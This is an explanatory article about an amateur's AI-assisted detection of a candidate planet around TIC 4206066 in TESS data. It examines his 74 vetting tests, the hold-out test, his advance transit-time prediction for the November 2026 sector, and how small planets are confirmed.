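Rabtsevich found a second pattern of dimming, which repeats every 11.13 days and might come from another planet. He told Wright that he considers it less convincing than the first.

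One reason to agree with him is that there are fewer dips to average. At this period, Sector 98 would contain only five dips and an ordinary sector two or three, compared with 17 or 18 in Sector 98 at 3.18 days. For dips of equal depth, the signal in Sector 98 would be a little over half as strong. A planet farther out crosses its star more slowly, so each dip would last about one and a half times as long, but this makes up only part of the difference.

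The period is also a little suspicious, because 11.13 is exactly 3.5 times 3.18. With rounding, the true ratio could be anywhere from 3.493 to 3.507, and the ratio of two unrelated periods would be this close to a whole or half number about 3 percent of the time.

The search program could create a link between the two signals, because two intervals of 11.13 days last as long as seven of 3.18 days. If one of the 11.13-day dips falls on a transit of the inner planet, every second one after it does too. A program that folds the light curve at 11.13 days will then average real transits with stretches that have none, and find a false dip about half as deep as the real ones. To avoid this, astronomers normally remove the first planet's transits before they look for a second planet.

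An echo probably doesn't fully explain the 11.13-day signal. With dips of 200 ppm and noise of 100 ppm, an echo would have a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 2.2 in Sector 98, too low to notice unless noise strengthened it. Folding at two or three times the first period would also produce stronger echoes than folding at 3.5 times. An easy test is to remove the 3.18-day transits. If the 11.13-day signal disappears too, it was never a second planet. Measuring the periods more precisely would also help. A ratio of 3.504, for example, would make an echo unlikely, while a ratio that stayed at 3.5000 would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

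If the second planet is real, it orbits at about 0.09 times the Earth–Sun distance and has an equilibrium temperature of roughly 590 to 780 K, assuming it reflects no light. Its gravity might make some of the inner planet's transits early or late, but the absence of such shifts would be only weak evidence against it. Nabbie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transit Timing Variations in TESS*, examined 175 stars with more than one planet candidate and found significant timing shifts in only 20. They also found that shifts are more often detectable when the planets orbit close together, and these two would be fairly widely spaced, with a period ratio of 3.5.

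A second planet would strengthen the case for the first, because one star is much less likely to show two unrelated false positives than just one. But the second signal would have to be convincing on its own, and five shallow dips in the best sector are unlikely to be enough.

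## The 74 tests meant to disprove the planet

According to Wright, Rabtsevich ran 74 tests with Claude Code to try to disprove his own hypothesis, and sent a report to MIT with his observing request. The public accounts of these tests are second-hand. Wright, Darth Sahara and PCWPlus all give the number 74, but they describe only one test, in which Claude Code had to predict dips in data hidden from it. Darth Sahara credits the site XDA for the story and PCWPlus credits Cybernews, so the three accounts are not separate examinations of the evidence. None of them gives the number of tests the candidate passed.

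Some of the other 73 tests are easy to guess, because astronomers have a standard set of checks. The site *the exoplanet hunter*, where an autonomous agent searches TESS data, lists four that its candidates have to pass. The agent compares alternate dips, looks for a second eclipse, compares the timing with that of known objects, and looks for neighbouring stars. Claude Code very likely suggested these four too. How much each could show about TIC 4206066 depends on which rival explanation it addresses.

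### Noise, the instrument and starspots

NASA's software uses a star's noise to estimate how often noise alone would imitate the signal. For the candidate TOI-260.01, NASA (2023) puts the probability at about 10⁻²⁴. A number that small is reliable only if the software describes the noise well, and it doesn't rule out a real dip caused by something other than a planet.

To test for instrument effects, astronomers check whether other stars on the same camera dimmed at the same moments, and whether the dips coincide with momentum dumps or scattered light. They also compare the dip at the centre of the star's image with the dip in the surrounding pixels, because light reflected inside the camera usually affects both. For TOI-260.01, the signal is about six times as strong at the centre. Light from a bright eclipsing binary can also leak into the pixels of a star far from it. Comparing the candidate's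 period and reference time with those of known binaries would reveal this, since two unrelated objects are very unlikely to share both.

Starspots are a poor explanation for a two-hour dip. If the star rotated once every 3.18 days, a spot near its equator would face Earth for about half of each rotation, or 38 hours, and the star would dim and recover gradually. Pulsating stars also brighten and fade smoothly. Astronomers test for both by fitting a smooth wave to the light curve at the candidate's period. They need to do this before removing slow variations from the data, because that step may also remove signs of spots or pulsation.

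### Two stars instead of a planet

Kevin Hardegree-Ullman told Wright that the biggest challenge in confirming planets is ruling out false positives. Eclipsing binaries, one source of false positives, are common in TESS data. *People Powered Planet Hunting with TESS* (Eisner, 2022) reports that a project with more than 30,000 volunteers found 139 new planet candidates and 4,584 possible eclipsing binaries and multiple-star systems, or about 33 for every planet candidate. Many of the binaries, though, probably had eclipses far too deep to mistake for a small planet.

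If TIC 4206066 were itself one of the eclipsing stars, the dips should be much deeper. Even the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, so one passing fully in front of TIC 4206066 would cause a dip about 60 times as deep as the proposed planet's. A companion star could cause a shallower dip by crossing only the edge of the disc, but such a grazing eclipse would last roughly half an hour. The reported dips last two hours, which is strong evidence against a grazing eclipse.

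A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, is a possible exception because it is about as wide as Earth. White dwarfs this close to Sun-like stars are rare. One would also pull TIC 4206066 back and forth at tens of kilometres per second, which would be obvious in the star's spectrum.

The more serious possibility is a faint binary star whose deep eclipses look shallow because its light mixes with that of TIC 4206066. Three checks on the light curve might reveal it.

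Astronomers compare the depths of odd-numbered and even-numbered dips to check whether a pair of stars could be causing them. A planet's dips all have the same depth. If two similar stars orbit each other every 6.36 days, each blocks the other once per orbit, so the system dims every 3.18 days, and a search program may mistake 3.18 days for the orbital period. The two stars are seldom identical, so their dips usually alternate between two depths.

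The tests also check for a secondary eclipse, a weaker dip when the fainter object passes behind the brighter one. On a circular orbit, it falls halfway between the main dips. A planet this small and close to its star would reflect at most 2 or 3 ppm of the star's light, too little for TESS to detect its loss. A visible secondary eclipse would therefore suggest a second star.

Finally, the tests check the shape of the dip. The proposed planet would take only two or three minutes to move fully onto the star's disc, so the dip would have steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Two stars of similar size take much longer to cover each other, so their eclipses look more like a V.

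With dips this shallow, all three checks are fairly insensitive. The table uses the earlier example of 17 dips of 200 ppm, each with 100 ppm of noise, and assumes that the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

| Check in Sector 98 | Expected from a planet | Smallest effect visible at 3 sigma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd against even dips | no difference in depth | a difference of about 145 ppm |
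| Secondary eclipse | 2 or 3 ppm at most | about 73 ppm |
| Middle hour of the dip against the rest | almost no difference | a difference of about 145 ppm |

A binary whose eclipses alternated between 240 and 160 ppm would pass the odd-even check, and one with a secondary eclipse of 50 ppm would usually pass the secondary-eclipse check. The shape check could catch a pure V, which would produce a 200 ppm difference, but not an eclipse with moderately sloping sides. So if Claude Code reported that the candidate had passed all three checks, those results ruled out the more lopsided binaries but left many others possible.

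### Which star is dimming

One TESS pixel is 21 arcseconds wide, about a ninetieth of the Moon's width, and a light curve usually adds up the light from several pixels. Other stars can easily fall inside that area, as they do for GJ 774.

The usual first step is to look up the neighbouring stars in the catalogue from Gaia, a European space telescope that measured the positions and brightnesses of almost two billion stars. If an eclipsing pair loses at most half its light, it must supply at least 400 ppm of the total to cause a 200 ppm dip, so it can be no more than 8.5 magnitudes fainter than the target. For a target of eighth to tenth magnitude, like the stars considered for TIC 4206066, only neighbours down to about magnitude 17 or 18 could cause the dip. Gaia's catalogue goes fainter than that, so it should list nearly all of them.

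The exceptions are stars within a few arcseconds of the target that are faint enough for its glare to hide. TIC 4206066 is close enough to Earth that it may have moved several arcseconds across the sky since the surveys of the 1950s. If so, photographs from those surveys show what lies behind its present position. They can't reveal a faint pair of stars that orbits TIC 4206066 itself, because the pair would have moved with it.

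If Gaia lists a neighbouring star that could be causing the dips, astronomers can check whether the centre of the light moves during them. When a neighbour dims, the centre shifts away from it. For a neighbour 20 arcseconds away and a 200 ppm dip, the shift is only 0.004 arcseconds, or about one five-thousandth of a pixel. Astronomers therefore often subtract an average image taken during the dips from one taken just before and after them. The resulting image shows a spot of light at the position of the star that dimmed.

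The result for TOI-260.01 gives an idea of the precision. The spot was 5.4 arcseconds from the target, with an uncertainty of about 2.7 arcseconds. This matches the target's position to within 2 sigma, but would also match many other positions within about eight arcseconds. The uncertainty for TIC 4206066 may be larger or smaller, depending on how strong its dips are.

Wanderers runs its automated light-curve checks first and then uses images to see whether the target or a neighbouring star dimmed. This order saves work because the image check takes more effort. But a candidate that has been through only the light-curve checks hasn't had the check most likely to expose a neighbour as the source. The accounts of Rabtsevich's tests don't mention images. If he gave Claude Code only light curves, none of the 74 tests could have shown which star dimmed.

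Every check also needs a threshold, such as how far the spot may lie from the target before an astronomer rejects the candidate. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* (Cowing, 2026) describes how Matthew Dallas and colleagues worked out thresholds for a free vetting program. They searched 324,530 TESS light curves, all from stars that the more sensitive Kepler telescope had also observed. Since the Kepler data showed which signals were real, they could measure how well the checks separated real signals from false ones. An agent that invents a check and a threshold for a single star has no such record of how often the check is wrong. Dallas and colleagues submitted their paper in late October, after Rabtsevich had finished his tests, but older free tools existed, including LATTE, which Eisner wrote and both professionals and volunteers use.

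### The hold-out test

In the one test that the press describes, Rabtsevich gave Claude Code two of the three TESS data sets and asked when the star should dim in the third. He hid each set in turn, and Wright reports that the predictions were correct in all three cases. This is a hold-out test, a common way to check whether a pattern extends beyond the data in which it was found.

The calculation behind such a prediction is simple. From the two visible sets, the program estimates a reference time *T*₀ and a period *P*. Then

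time of transit *n* = *T*₀ + *n* × *P*

The program lists the predicted dip times that fall within the hidden set and checks whether the star is fainter then. It has to average the brightness over all of these times because a single dip this shallow may not stand out from the noise.

A two-hour dip fills 2.6 percent of a 3.18-day cycle, so if the hidden set contained a regular dip at a random point in the cycle, a prediction would match it by luck about one time in 38. Three lucky matches are more likely than the one in 55,000 that multiplying those odds gives, because the three predictions use the same three sets of dips. If all the dips follow one timetable, every version of the test will succeed, and if one set doesn't follow it, more than one version is likely to fail.

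A fairer estimate starts with the Sector 98 data, which could predict the 2020 dips to within about seven hours either way. A random dip would land in that 14-hour window about 18 percent of the time. The 2020 and 2025–26 dips fix the period closely enough to predict the 2018 dips to well within two hours, and a match that close would happen by chance 2.6 percent of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 1 in 200 chance of both matches happening by luck. This is still good evidence against a coincidence, provided the older dips are clear enough to time reliably.

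Predicting the 2020 dips is the easiest of the three versions, because there are data from before and after them. Predicting the 2025–26 dips is the hardest, because an error of ten seconds in the period grows to more than an hour and a half over the five years after 2020. If only six of the 23 reported dips come from the older sets, their combined signal-to-noise ratio in the example would be 4.9. A search through all possible periods could easily confuse a signal that weak with noise. Claude Code would probably have needed to know the 3.18-day period in advance, and that period came from Sector 98, the set it was supposed to predict.

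A larger problem is that, in Wright's account, Rabtsevich already knew that all three data sets agreed when he hid one from Claude Code. The hold-out test could still have exposed a programming mistake or a sloppy match, but he would probably never have run it on a star whose dips did not line up. Darth Sahara says that Rabtsevich hid the data from the model beforehand, which would keep the model from copying the answer but would not correct for how he chose the star.

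The real test was his first look at the older data. If he checked only TIC 4206066, the chance of agreement by luck was about one in 200. If he checked 20 stars and kept the one that agreed, the chance of at least one lucky match rises to about 10 percent, and for 200 stars it rises to 63 percent. The press accounts suggest that he had already settled on the star, but they don't give the number of others he had examined in the same way.

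Even a blind prediction of when a star will dim can't show whether the cause is a planet or a pair of eclipsing stars. Stellar eclipses are so regular that astronomers look for planets by studying changes in their timing, according to NASA's *TESS Finds Possible New Worlds Using Stellar Eclipses*. Another candidate, TOI-4000.01, dims every 3.70 days, a period known to within half a second, so astronomers could predict its dips a year ahead to within a few minutes. But it has been classed as a false positive since December 2025, according to Raetz (2026) in *TOI-4000 .01 (Exoplanet, Candidate)*.

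### One agent in three roles

Claude Code apparently wrote the tests, ran them and helped to interpret the results, so a mistake in shared code could affect dozens of tests. For example, if the program that prepares the light curve creates or deepens the dips, every test that uses that light curve will have the same error. An agent asked to disprove a planet may also choose tests that are easy to program instead of those most likely to disprove it, and someone without training in astronomy may not notice which tests are missing.

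Rabtsevich answered that he pushed the models "round after round" and cross-checked them, which is a reasonable defence against programming errors. Wolk (2026), in *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate*, gives an example of such an error from another search. For a week, Joshua Wolk and Claude could not find their object in any older survey. Then a newer Claude model noticed a bug in the orbit calculations that had affected every earlier attempt. After fixing it, they found the object in 13 archive images. But Wolk had reason to suspect a mistake because the search kept failing, and an error that makes a planet look more convincing would not give researchers that reason to check.

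Pushing the models helps only if it is done even-handedly. If Rabtsevich questioned results against the planet more often than results for it, more rounds would make the case look stronger without adding evidence. He may well have been equally strict with both, and a record of the failed tests would show it. Some failures would be normal. If each of 74 independent tests wrongly rejected a real planet 5 percent of the time, a real planet would fail three or four on average and pass all of them only about one time in 45. A perfect score would suggest that the tests were lenient or that many repeated each other.

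This is why the number 74 means little by itself. A test is useful to the extent that a planet would pass it more often than the alternative would. If a planet and a faint background binary start out equally likely, one test that a planet nearly always passes but four out of five such binaries fail changes the odds to about five to one in favour of the planet, while seventy tests that both would pass equally often leave the odds unchanged. Ten ways of removing the star's slow variations, followed by ten measurements of the same period, could add 20 to the count while hardly affecting the chance that the light comes from a neighbouring star.

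Rabtsevich could measure how reliable his tests are by giving Claude Code unlabelled light curves of known planets and known false positives, with dips about as shallow as those of TIC 4206066, and checking what fraction it sorts correctly. The press has not reported any such trial.

Someone else's analysis would be better still, especially if it used different software and the original images. 日本時事新聞's *アマチュア2人がAIで系外惑星の候補探し OpenAI公表、2件は専門家も同じ信号* (2026) reports that a SETI Institute astronomer examined data for two signals from an amateur's AI-assisted search and found them too. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain those two signals, but a background binary would have shown up in both analyses.

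## The advance prediction and the TESS observation of November 2026

Rabtsevich ran all 74 tests on measurements that TESS had made before he chose the star, so only new data could provide an independent test. TESS was due to collect them from 31 October to 26 November 2026. No result had appeared by early December, but this does not indicate failure, because the data may not be public until 26 January 2027. According to NASA's *Observing dates*, each sector's data must reach the public archive within two months of the sector's end.

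### The request to MIT

Most places on the two-minute list go to researchers who apply long in advance. NASA's *D.3C(S) TESS General Investigator* (2025), the call for proposals for September 2026 to September 2027, offers them about 8,000 places per sector. Someone who finds a star in September and wants it measured in November can instead apply to MIT's Director's Discretionary Targets programme, which takes proposals all year and has up to 500 two-minute places per sector.

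MIT asks applicants to email a completed proposal and list of stars, normally six weeks before the sector begins. The deadline for this sector was 19 September, but MIT sometimes accepts proposals up to two weeks before the start. Rabtsevich spent about two weeks of September on his search, so he either applied almost immediately or applied late. The instructions list no restriction on who may apply.

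The mission's principal investigator, a scientist chosen by the investigator, and the operations team review each request. They also check that the star's image will fall on one of the camera's detectors. MIT doesn't publish the scientific criteria or the success rate. Its list of requests runs from 001 to 107, with only 082 missing. That means nearly all proposals succeed if MIT numbers each one when it arrives, but if it numbers only the ones it approves, the rejection rate can't be inferred from the list.

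Rabtsevich's request is number 100. The next seven requests each cover one or two stars, and six of them mention planet candidates in their titles. Approving a single star requires little from MIT, since an earlier request covered 14,838 stars.

The title of the request describes TIC 4206066 as "a nearby K-dwarf", a detail that the press left out. K-dwarfs are orange stars that are cooler than the Sun and usually 0.6 to 0.85 times as wide. This fits the planet's reported temperature, which had already suggested a smaller, cooler star. A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would block roughly 230 to 460 ppm of such a star's light, so the dips may be deeper than the 200 ppm used in the earlier examples.

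### What the approval changed

Wright says that Rabtsevich asked for TESS to be "positioned to observe" the star. The approval did not affect where the telescope pointed. The dates are those of Sector 110, the twelfth of sixteen consecutive sectors in the southern sky, according to MIT's *Observation Sector 110*. NASA's call for proposals already listed that sector in July 2025, four months before TESS began collecting the data in which Rabtsevich found his signal. The listed dates were the same, and the listed pointing differs from the final one by less than a hundredth of a degree.

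TESS would have recorded the star in its 200-second full-frame images even without his request. The approval added a small cut-out image of the star every two minutes. MIT had agreed only to save these more frequent readings, and someone still has to analyse them. PCWPlus correctly reports that the star was added to the telescope's task list, but the article's subheading says that NASA's telescope will check the theory, which wrongly suggests that someone at NASA had agreed to investigate it.

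The faster, two-minute readings make the dips only slightly easier to detect. NASA explains that TESS builds both these readings and the full-frame images from two-second exposures, and in both cases discards the highest and lowest of every ten to remove cosmic rays. TESS therefore collects about the same amount of starlight during a two-hour dip either way. The practical gain is that NASA's software does more of the processing. Before searching the two-minute data for transits, it subtracts the background light, chooses which pixels to add up and corrects for instrument effects. For the full-frame images, it only calibrates the pictures, and users do the other steps themselves.

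### Publishing the times in advance

In the week of his thread, about three weeks before the sector began, Rabtsevich posted the expected times of the dips on Zenodo, a public repository that dates each record. This was probably his best decision in the project. In the hold-out test, he already knew that the three sets of data agreed, but in October 2026 neither he nor Claude Code could know how the star's brightness would change in November.

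Fixing the times in advance also makes a false detection by chance much less likely. The test checks one place in the cycle instead of 38, and Gaussian noise would produce a 3-sigma dip there about one time in 740, so a 3-sigma threshold is reasonable.

Rabtsevich could still try several ways of cleaning the new light curve, or leave out a transit because of scattered light, and keep the version with the clearest dips. The press accounts mention only the predicted transit times. A stricter prediction would also give the uncertainty of each time, the expected depth, the method of analysis and the result that would count as a failure. Without those details, people could disagree about whether a 2-sigma dip 40 minutes late confirmed the prediction.

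Rabtsevich has promised to post the result even if the prediction fails. This matters because people tend to announce successes and forget failures, which makes the published record look better than it should. Others can easily hold Rabtsevich to the promise, because MIT gives applicants no period of exclusive access and releases their data with the rest of the sector. Anyone with the Zenodo times can do the comparison on the same day as Rabtsevich.

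### How timing errors grow

As with the older data, the timing error caused by a small error in the period grows with every orbit. About 107 orbits separate the middle of Sector 98 from the middle of Sector 110, so a one-minute error in the period would shift the November predictions by nearly two hours, which is the whole length of a dip.

The older data keep the error far below that. Suppose that the 2018 dips, taken together, give the time of a transit to within 15 minutes, that the dips in Sector 98 do the same, and that 830 orbits lie between them. The two timing errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the 830 orbits share the result:

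error in the period = √(15² + 15²) ÷ 830 ≈ 0.026 minutes, or about 1.5 seconds

An error of 1.5 seconds per orbit adds up to just under three minutes over 107 more orbits. The table shows how much worse the prediction would be with a shorter record. The first two rows assume a timing error of 15 minutes for each single dip, and the other two assume the same error for each group of dips.

| Dips used to find the period | Error in the period | Error added after 107 orbits |
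| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary sector (eight dips) | about 140 seconds | about 4 hours |
| Sector 98 alone (17 dips) | about 45 seconds | about 80 minutes |
| Sector 98 and 2020 | about 2.2 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| Sector 98 and 2018 | about 1.5 seconds | about 3 minutes |

The starting time for the prediction is also uncertain. Including the 15 minutes assumed for Sector 98, the total error for November is about 17 minutes. This is a cautious estimate, since 17 dips should fix the time more precisely. A prediction off by 17 minutes still covers 86 percent of a two-hour dip, but one off by 80 minutes covers only a third, so most of the signal would be lost in the comparison.

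Established planets can miss their predicted transit times by much more. *TESS transit times and updated ephemerides for HD 1397 b, WASP-161 b* (Stinga 2026) compared the transits of three planets with published predictions. For HD 1397 b, the predictions for 2025 and 2026 had uncertainties of 1.4 to 5.7 hours, and they were off by between 3.5 minutes and 6.3 hours. Nobody took these misses as evidence against the planet, because the predictions were so uncertain. After fitting TESS data from 2018 to 2026, Stinga could predict the three planets' 2027 transits to within a minute. TIC 4206066 has a similarly long record, so a miss of several hours would be much harder to attribute to an uncertain prediction.

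This precision depends on the older dips being real. If they are chance alignments of noise, they have made the estimated period less accurate, and the true uncertainty is the 80 minutes given by the Sector 98 data alone.

### How clearly the dips should show

Eight transits, or occasionally nine, occur in 26 days. TESS usually misses some of them because it stops observing about once a week to send data to Earth, and sometimes stops for other reasons. Sector 91 lasted four weeks and produced 23.11 days of data, according to NASA's *sector91 summary*. Sector 99 produced only 19.98 days, according to NASA's *sector99 summary*, because observations of the comet 3I/ATLAS interrupted it for a week. Sector 110 will contain about seven usable transits if it loses time at the same rate as Sector 91, or about six at the rate of Sector 99.

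The strength of the signal also depends on the noise, which the press accounts don't give for this star. For a star of ninth or tenth magnitude, TESS's noise over two hours is typically around 100 ppm, and variation in the star can raise it. The table applies the earlier signal-to-noise formula to seven transits. The percentages are the chances that a real signal would reach 3 sigma at the predicted times.

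| Noise over one transit | Dips of 200 ppm | Dips of 340 ppm (star 0.7 times as wide as the Sun) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ppm | 5.3 (99%) | 9.0 (over 99%) |
| 150 ppm | 3.5 (70%) | 6.0 (over 99%) |
| 200 ppm | 2.6 (36%) | 4.5 (93%) |

The noise is probably higher, or the dips shallower, than in the table's best case of 340 ppm dips with 100 ppm noise. That case would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6 in an ordinary sector and 14 in Sector 98. The official searches would be unlikely to miss a signal that strong three times, after 2018, after 2020 and in 2026.

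Rabtsevich can estimate the November signal-to-noise ratio by scaling from his Sector 98 result, without guessing at the noise. Seven transits should give about 64 percent of the ratio that 17 gave, so a ratio of 8 in Sector 98 would become about 5 in November. The ratio should be slightly lower than that, because he chose this star for its strong signal, and noise has probably strengthened the signals that stand out most in a large search.

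A ratio of 5 would be a clear success for a prediction with fixed times, but it would fall short of the 7.1 that NASA's software requires when it searches the two-minute data without using predicted times. The software could therefore report no planet candidate in Sector 110 even if every dip occurred on time. Anyone testing the prediction will have to measure the star's brightness at the published times rather than rely on the automatic report.

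The November data probably won't settle whether there is a second planet, because the sector can include only two or three of the dips that recur every 11.13 days.

### What each outcome would mean

If the star dims at the published times and by the expected amount, noise and instrument faults become very unlikely explanations. For someone who had thought a false alarm and a real dip equally likely, a dip of 3 sigma or more at the right times would make the real dip about 700 times as likely. It would barely change the odds between a planet and a faint eclipsing binary, because a binary's eclipses would be just as regular. The extra transits would help a little in telling the two apart. In the 200 ppm example, having 24 transits from the two sectors would lower the smallest detectable difference between odd and even dips from about 145 to 120 ppm.

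The candidate at GJ 774 has already had a similar test. Tripp used data from 2019 to 2023 to predict when the star would dim in 2026, and the dips arrived on schedule with a depth of 304 ± 43 ppm, a 7-sigma result. However, about 40 percent of the missing light seemed to come from the position of the companion star. That result, at 2 to 3 sigma, fits poorly with a planet that is supposed to orbit the brighter star. Tripp still calls it a candidate, and a successful prediction for TIC 4206066 would leave the candidate there in roughly the same position.

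If there is no dip at the predicted times, how much this counts against the planet depends on how strong the signal should have been. If the expected ratio is 5.3, a real signal would come out below 1 only about once in 100,000 tries, so a result that low would all but rule out the planet. If the expected ratio is 2.6, a real signal would come out below 1 about one time in 20, so the result would be evidence against the planet but not conclusive. Before abandoning the candidate, Rabtsevich would also have to check for a mistake in the published times, for example by folding the new data at 3.18 days and looking at the whole cycle.

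A real planet can stop transiting if its orbit tilts out of line with Earth. *A wobbly exoplanet vanished—but astronomers aren't worried* (Paul, 2026) reports the first observed case, a giant planet about 1,000 light-years away that still exists. Such a tilt would be a weak explanation for a missing transit in November 2026. Astronomers have found thousands of transiting planets and seen only one stop, and this candidate would have had to transit from 2018 until early 2026 and then stop within ten months.

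Dips at the wrong time would be the most confusing outcome. An error of 10 or 20 minutes would be within the uncertainty. If the dips came an hour or two early or late, the most likely explanation would be a real signal in Sector 98 that had been wrongly matched with the older data, since Sector 98 alone allows errors of about that size. An error of a day would be too large for either explanation, so the dip would more likely be noise. A dip away from the predicted times would need to reach about 4 sigma to be as convincing as a 3 sigma dip at the right times, because the search would again cover dozens of places in the cycle.

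The depth could also differ from the earlier value. With seven transits and noise of 100 ppm, the measured depth would have an uncertainty of about 38 ppm, so noise could easily explain a depth of 160 ppm instead of 200. A dip half or twice as deep as before would again suggest a neighbouring star, but a difference in data processing would be worth ruling out first. NASA's two-minute light curves include a correction for neighbours' light, and the light curves that Rabtsevich used for Sector 98 may have handled that light differently. Measuring both sectors from the images in the same way would show whether the change was real.

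## How candidates are confirmed and how many survive

Even if TIC 4206066 dimmed as predicted in November, two main alternatives to the proposed planet would remain: a faint eclipsing binary whose light mixes with the star's, and a larger planet orbiting a hidden companion star. More TESS data would do little to rule out either. Astronomers would want to measure the neighbouring stars separately, take a much sharper image and check whether the star wobbles. If they can't measure the wobble, they can still calculate how likely the alternatives are.

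### Checking the neighbours from the ground

A ground-based telescope typically blurs a star into a spot one or two arcseconds wide, so it can separate most of the stars that share one 21-arcsecond TESS pixel. But the atmosphere makes starlight flicker, often by more than the few hundred ppm that TIC 4206066 dims by, so a small telescope probably couldn't detect the proposed planet's transit. It could still show whether a neighbouring star was dimming instead.

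This works because a faint neighbour has to dim a lot to affect the combined light:

neighbour's dip = dip in the combined light ÷ neighbour's share of the light

To cause a combined dip of 300 ppm, a neighbour that supplies 1 percent of the light must dim by 3 percent, and one that supplies 0.1 percent must dim by 30 percent. Many university and amateur telescopes can detect changes that large. If every neighbour stays steady through a predicted transit, the dip must come from TIC 4206066 or from something too close to it for the telescope to distinguish.

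Observers would have to wait for a transit that happens at night. The period is 3.18 days, so each transit comes more than four hours later in the day than the last. A single observatory might catch one or two in a row and then none for almost two weeks.

### Looking for a hidden companion

This check would miss a companion star less than about an arcsecond away. Suppose TIC 4206066 has a red dwarf companion that is 0.3 times as wide as the Sun and supplies 5 percent of the combined light. To lower the total by 300 ppm, a planet would have to block 0.6 percent of the red dwarf's light, which would make it about 2.5 times as wide as Earth. Rabtsevich would still have found a planet, but it would orbit the red dwarf and probably have a thick layer of gas.

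Astronomers search for such companions with high-resolution imaging. Adaptive optics uses a flexible mirror to correct the atmosphere's blurring, while speckle imaging combines thousands of exposures too short for the blur to build up. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* (Collier, Giacalone and colleagues, 2026) describes speckle images from the two Gemini telescopes, which use 60-millisecond exposures and can reveal companions five to eight magnitudes (roughly 100 to 1,600 times) fainter than the main star. Each observation produces a contrast curve, which gives the faintest companion detectable at each distance from the star.

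A typical image can't reveal much within about 0.3 arcseconds of a star, so the closest companion stars remain hidden. For TIC 4206066, which is 116 light-years away, that angle corresponds to 11 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. For the example that Collier and colleagues use, a star 326 light-years away, it corresponds to 30 times that distance. Based on the usual spread of distances between companion stars, roughly a third of companions would stay hidden at TIC 4206066, compared with more than two-fifths at the more distant star. Gaia's measurements of the star's position can expose some of these hidden companions, because they make the star move in a way a single star wouldn't. Gaia's data are public, so Rabtsevich could already check this.

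### Measuring the star's wobble

A planet and its star orbit their common centre of mass. The star's light shifts slightly to the blue when the star moves towards Earth and to the red when it moves away. Astronomers measure these shifts in the star's spectrum and convert them to the star's speed along the line of sight, called its radial velocity.

The size of the wobble depends on the planet's speed and on how much lighter it is than the star:

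star's speed = planet's speed × (planet's mass ÷ star's mass)

If TIC 4206066 has 0.8 times the Sun's mass, which is typical of a K-dwarf, a planet with a 3.18-day period orbits it at about 134 kilometres per second. The proposed planet's mass is unknown, but at three times Earth's mass, it would be about 89,000 times lighter than the star. The star would then move 89,000 times more slowly than the planet, at 1.5 metres per second, or about walking pace. This motion would shift the wavelength of the star's light by five parts in a billion.

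| Object on a 3.18-day orbit | Speed of the star |
| --- | --- |
| Planet of 2.5 Earth masses | 1.3 m/s |
| Planet of 3 Earth masses | 1.5 m/s |
| Planet of 5 Earth masses | 2.5 m/s |
| Planet of Jupiter's mass | 160 m/s |
| One of the smallest stars | about 13,000 m/s |

Three Earth masses is a reasonable assumption, though perhaps a little high. For TOI-5961 b, a planet 1.38 times as wide as Earth, Collier and colleagues estimate 2.47 Earth masses from the average relation between planets' sizes and masses.

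A few ordinary spectra would be enough to rule out a star or giant planet orbiting TIC 4206066 every 3.18 days. Detecting a wobble of 1.5 metres per second is much harder, because the best spectrographs reach a precision of about one metre per second, or somewhat better, on bright, quiet stars. Astronomers can average many measurements, and the transits already give them the period and timing of the wobble. With *N* well-spread measurements, the uncertainty in its size is then roughly

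uncertainty ≈ precision of one measurement × √(2 ÷ *N*)

A 5-sigma detection requires an uncertainty of 0.3 metres per second. That takes about 22 measurements if each is precise to one metre per second, or about 90 if each is precise to two. The star itself may also alter the measured velocity, sometimes by more than a metre per second, because gas rises and sinks at its surface and dark spots distort its spectral lines.

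Confirming a giant planet is much easier because it makes its star wobble more. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) describes one detected with only seven measurements from a 6.5-metre telescope in Chile, around a star far fainter than TIC 4206066. Each measurement was uncertain by 10 to 13 metres per second, but the star's wobble was 74 ± 25 metres per second, about 50 times as large as the wobble expected for TIC 4206066.

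A wobble of about 1.5 metres per second in step with the transits would be very strong evidence for a planet and would also give its mass. Finding no wobble would be ambiguous, because the planet might be lighter than expected, or the dips might come from a faint background binary, which wouldn't make TIC 4206066 wobble.

### How statistical validation works

For many small planets, astronomers never measure a mass and often validate the planet by probability instead. A 2016 study validated 1,284 Kepler planets this way.

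TRICERATOPS, a program designed for TESS, starts with a list of scenarios for the target star and for every nearby star whose light reaches the same pixels. They include a planet around the target, a planet around an unseen companion, and an eclipsing binary in the background. For each scenario the program needs a prior, which is how common such an arrangement is. It also needs a likelihood, which is how well the scenario explains the light curve. To calculate the likelihood, it generates many random versions of the scenario (a million in the study by Collier and colleagues), computes the light curve each would produce, and averages how well they match the data. Then

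probability of a scenario = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all scenarios)

The false-positive probability is one minus the total probability of the scenarios in which a planet transits the target star. The program also reports the probability that the signal comes from a known neighbour. A candidate counts as validated if the false-positive probability is below 1.5 percent and the neighbour probability is below 0.1 percent. It is a "possible planet" if the neighbour probability is below 0.1 percent but the false-positive probability is at least 1.5 percent and below 50 percent. A candidate with a neighbour probability of 10 percent or more is a likely false positive.

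The TRICERATOPS calculation assumes that the dip is real, so Collier and colleagues first rejected signals with a signal-to-noise ratio below 7. For TIC 4206066, the November observations would test whether the dip is real, and TRICERATOPS would then estimate what causes it. The program is free, so Claude Code could run it, and may have done so as one of the 74 tests.

### Small planets need the sharp images

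Collier and colleagues measured how much high-resolution imaging affects a candidate's calculated false-positive probability. They started with 603 official TESS candidates and calculated this probability for 443. For the 264 with suitable images, they ran the calculation with and without the contrast curve, keeping everything else the same.

With imaging, they validated 68 of the 264 candidates. Only 19 of those would have passed without it. Imaging made the most difference for small planets. All 22 validated planets less than 1.7 times Earth's width needed it, compared with two of the six more than four times Earth's width. A planet 1.4 times Earth's width falls in the smaller group.

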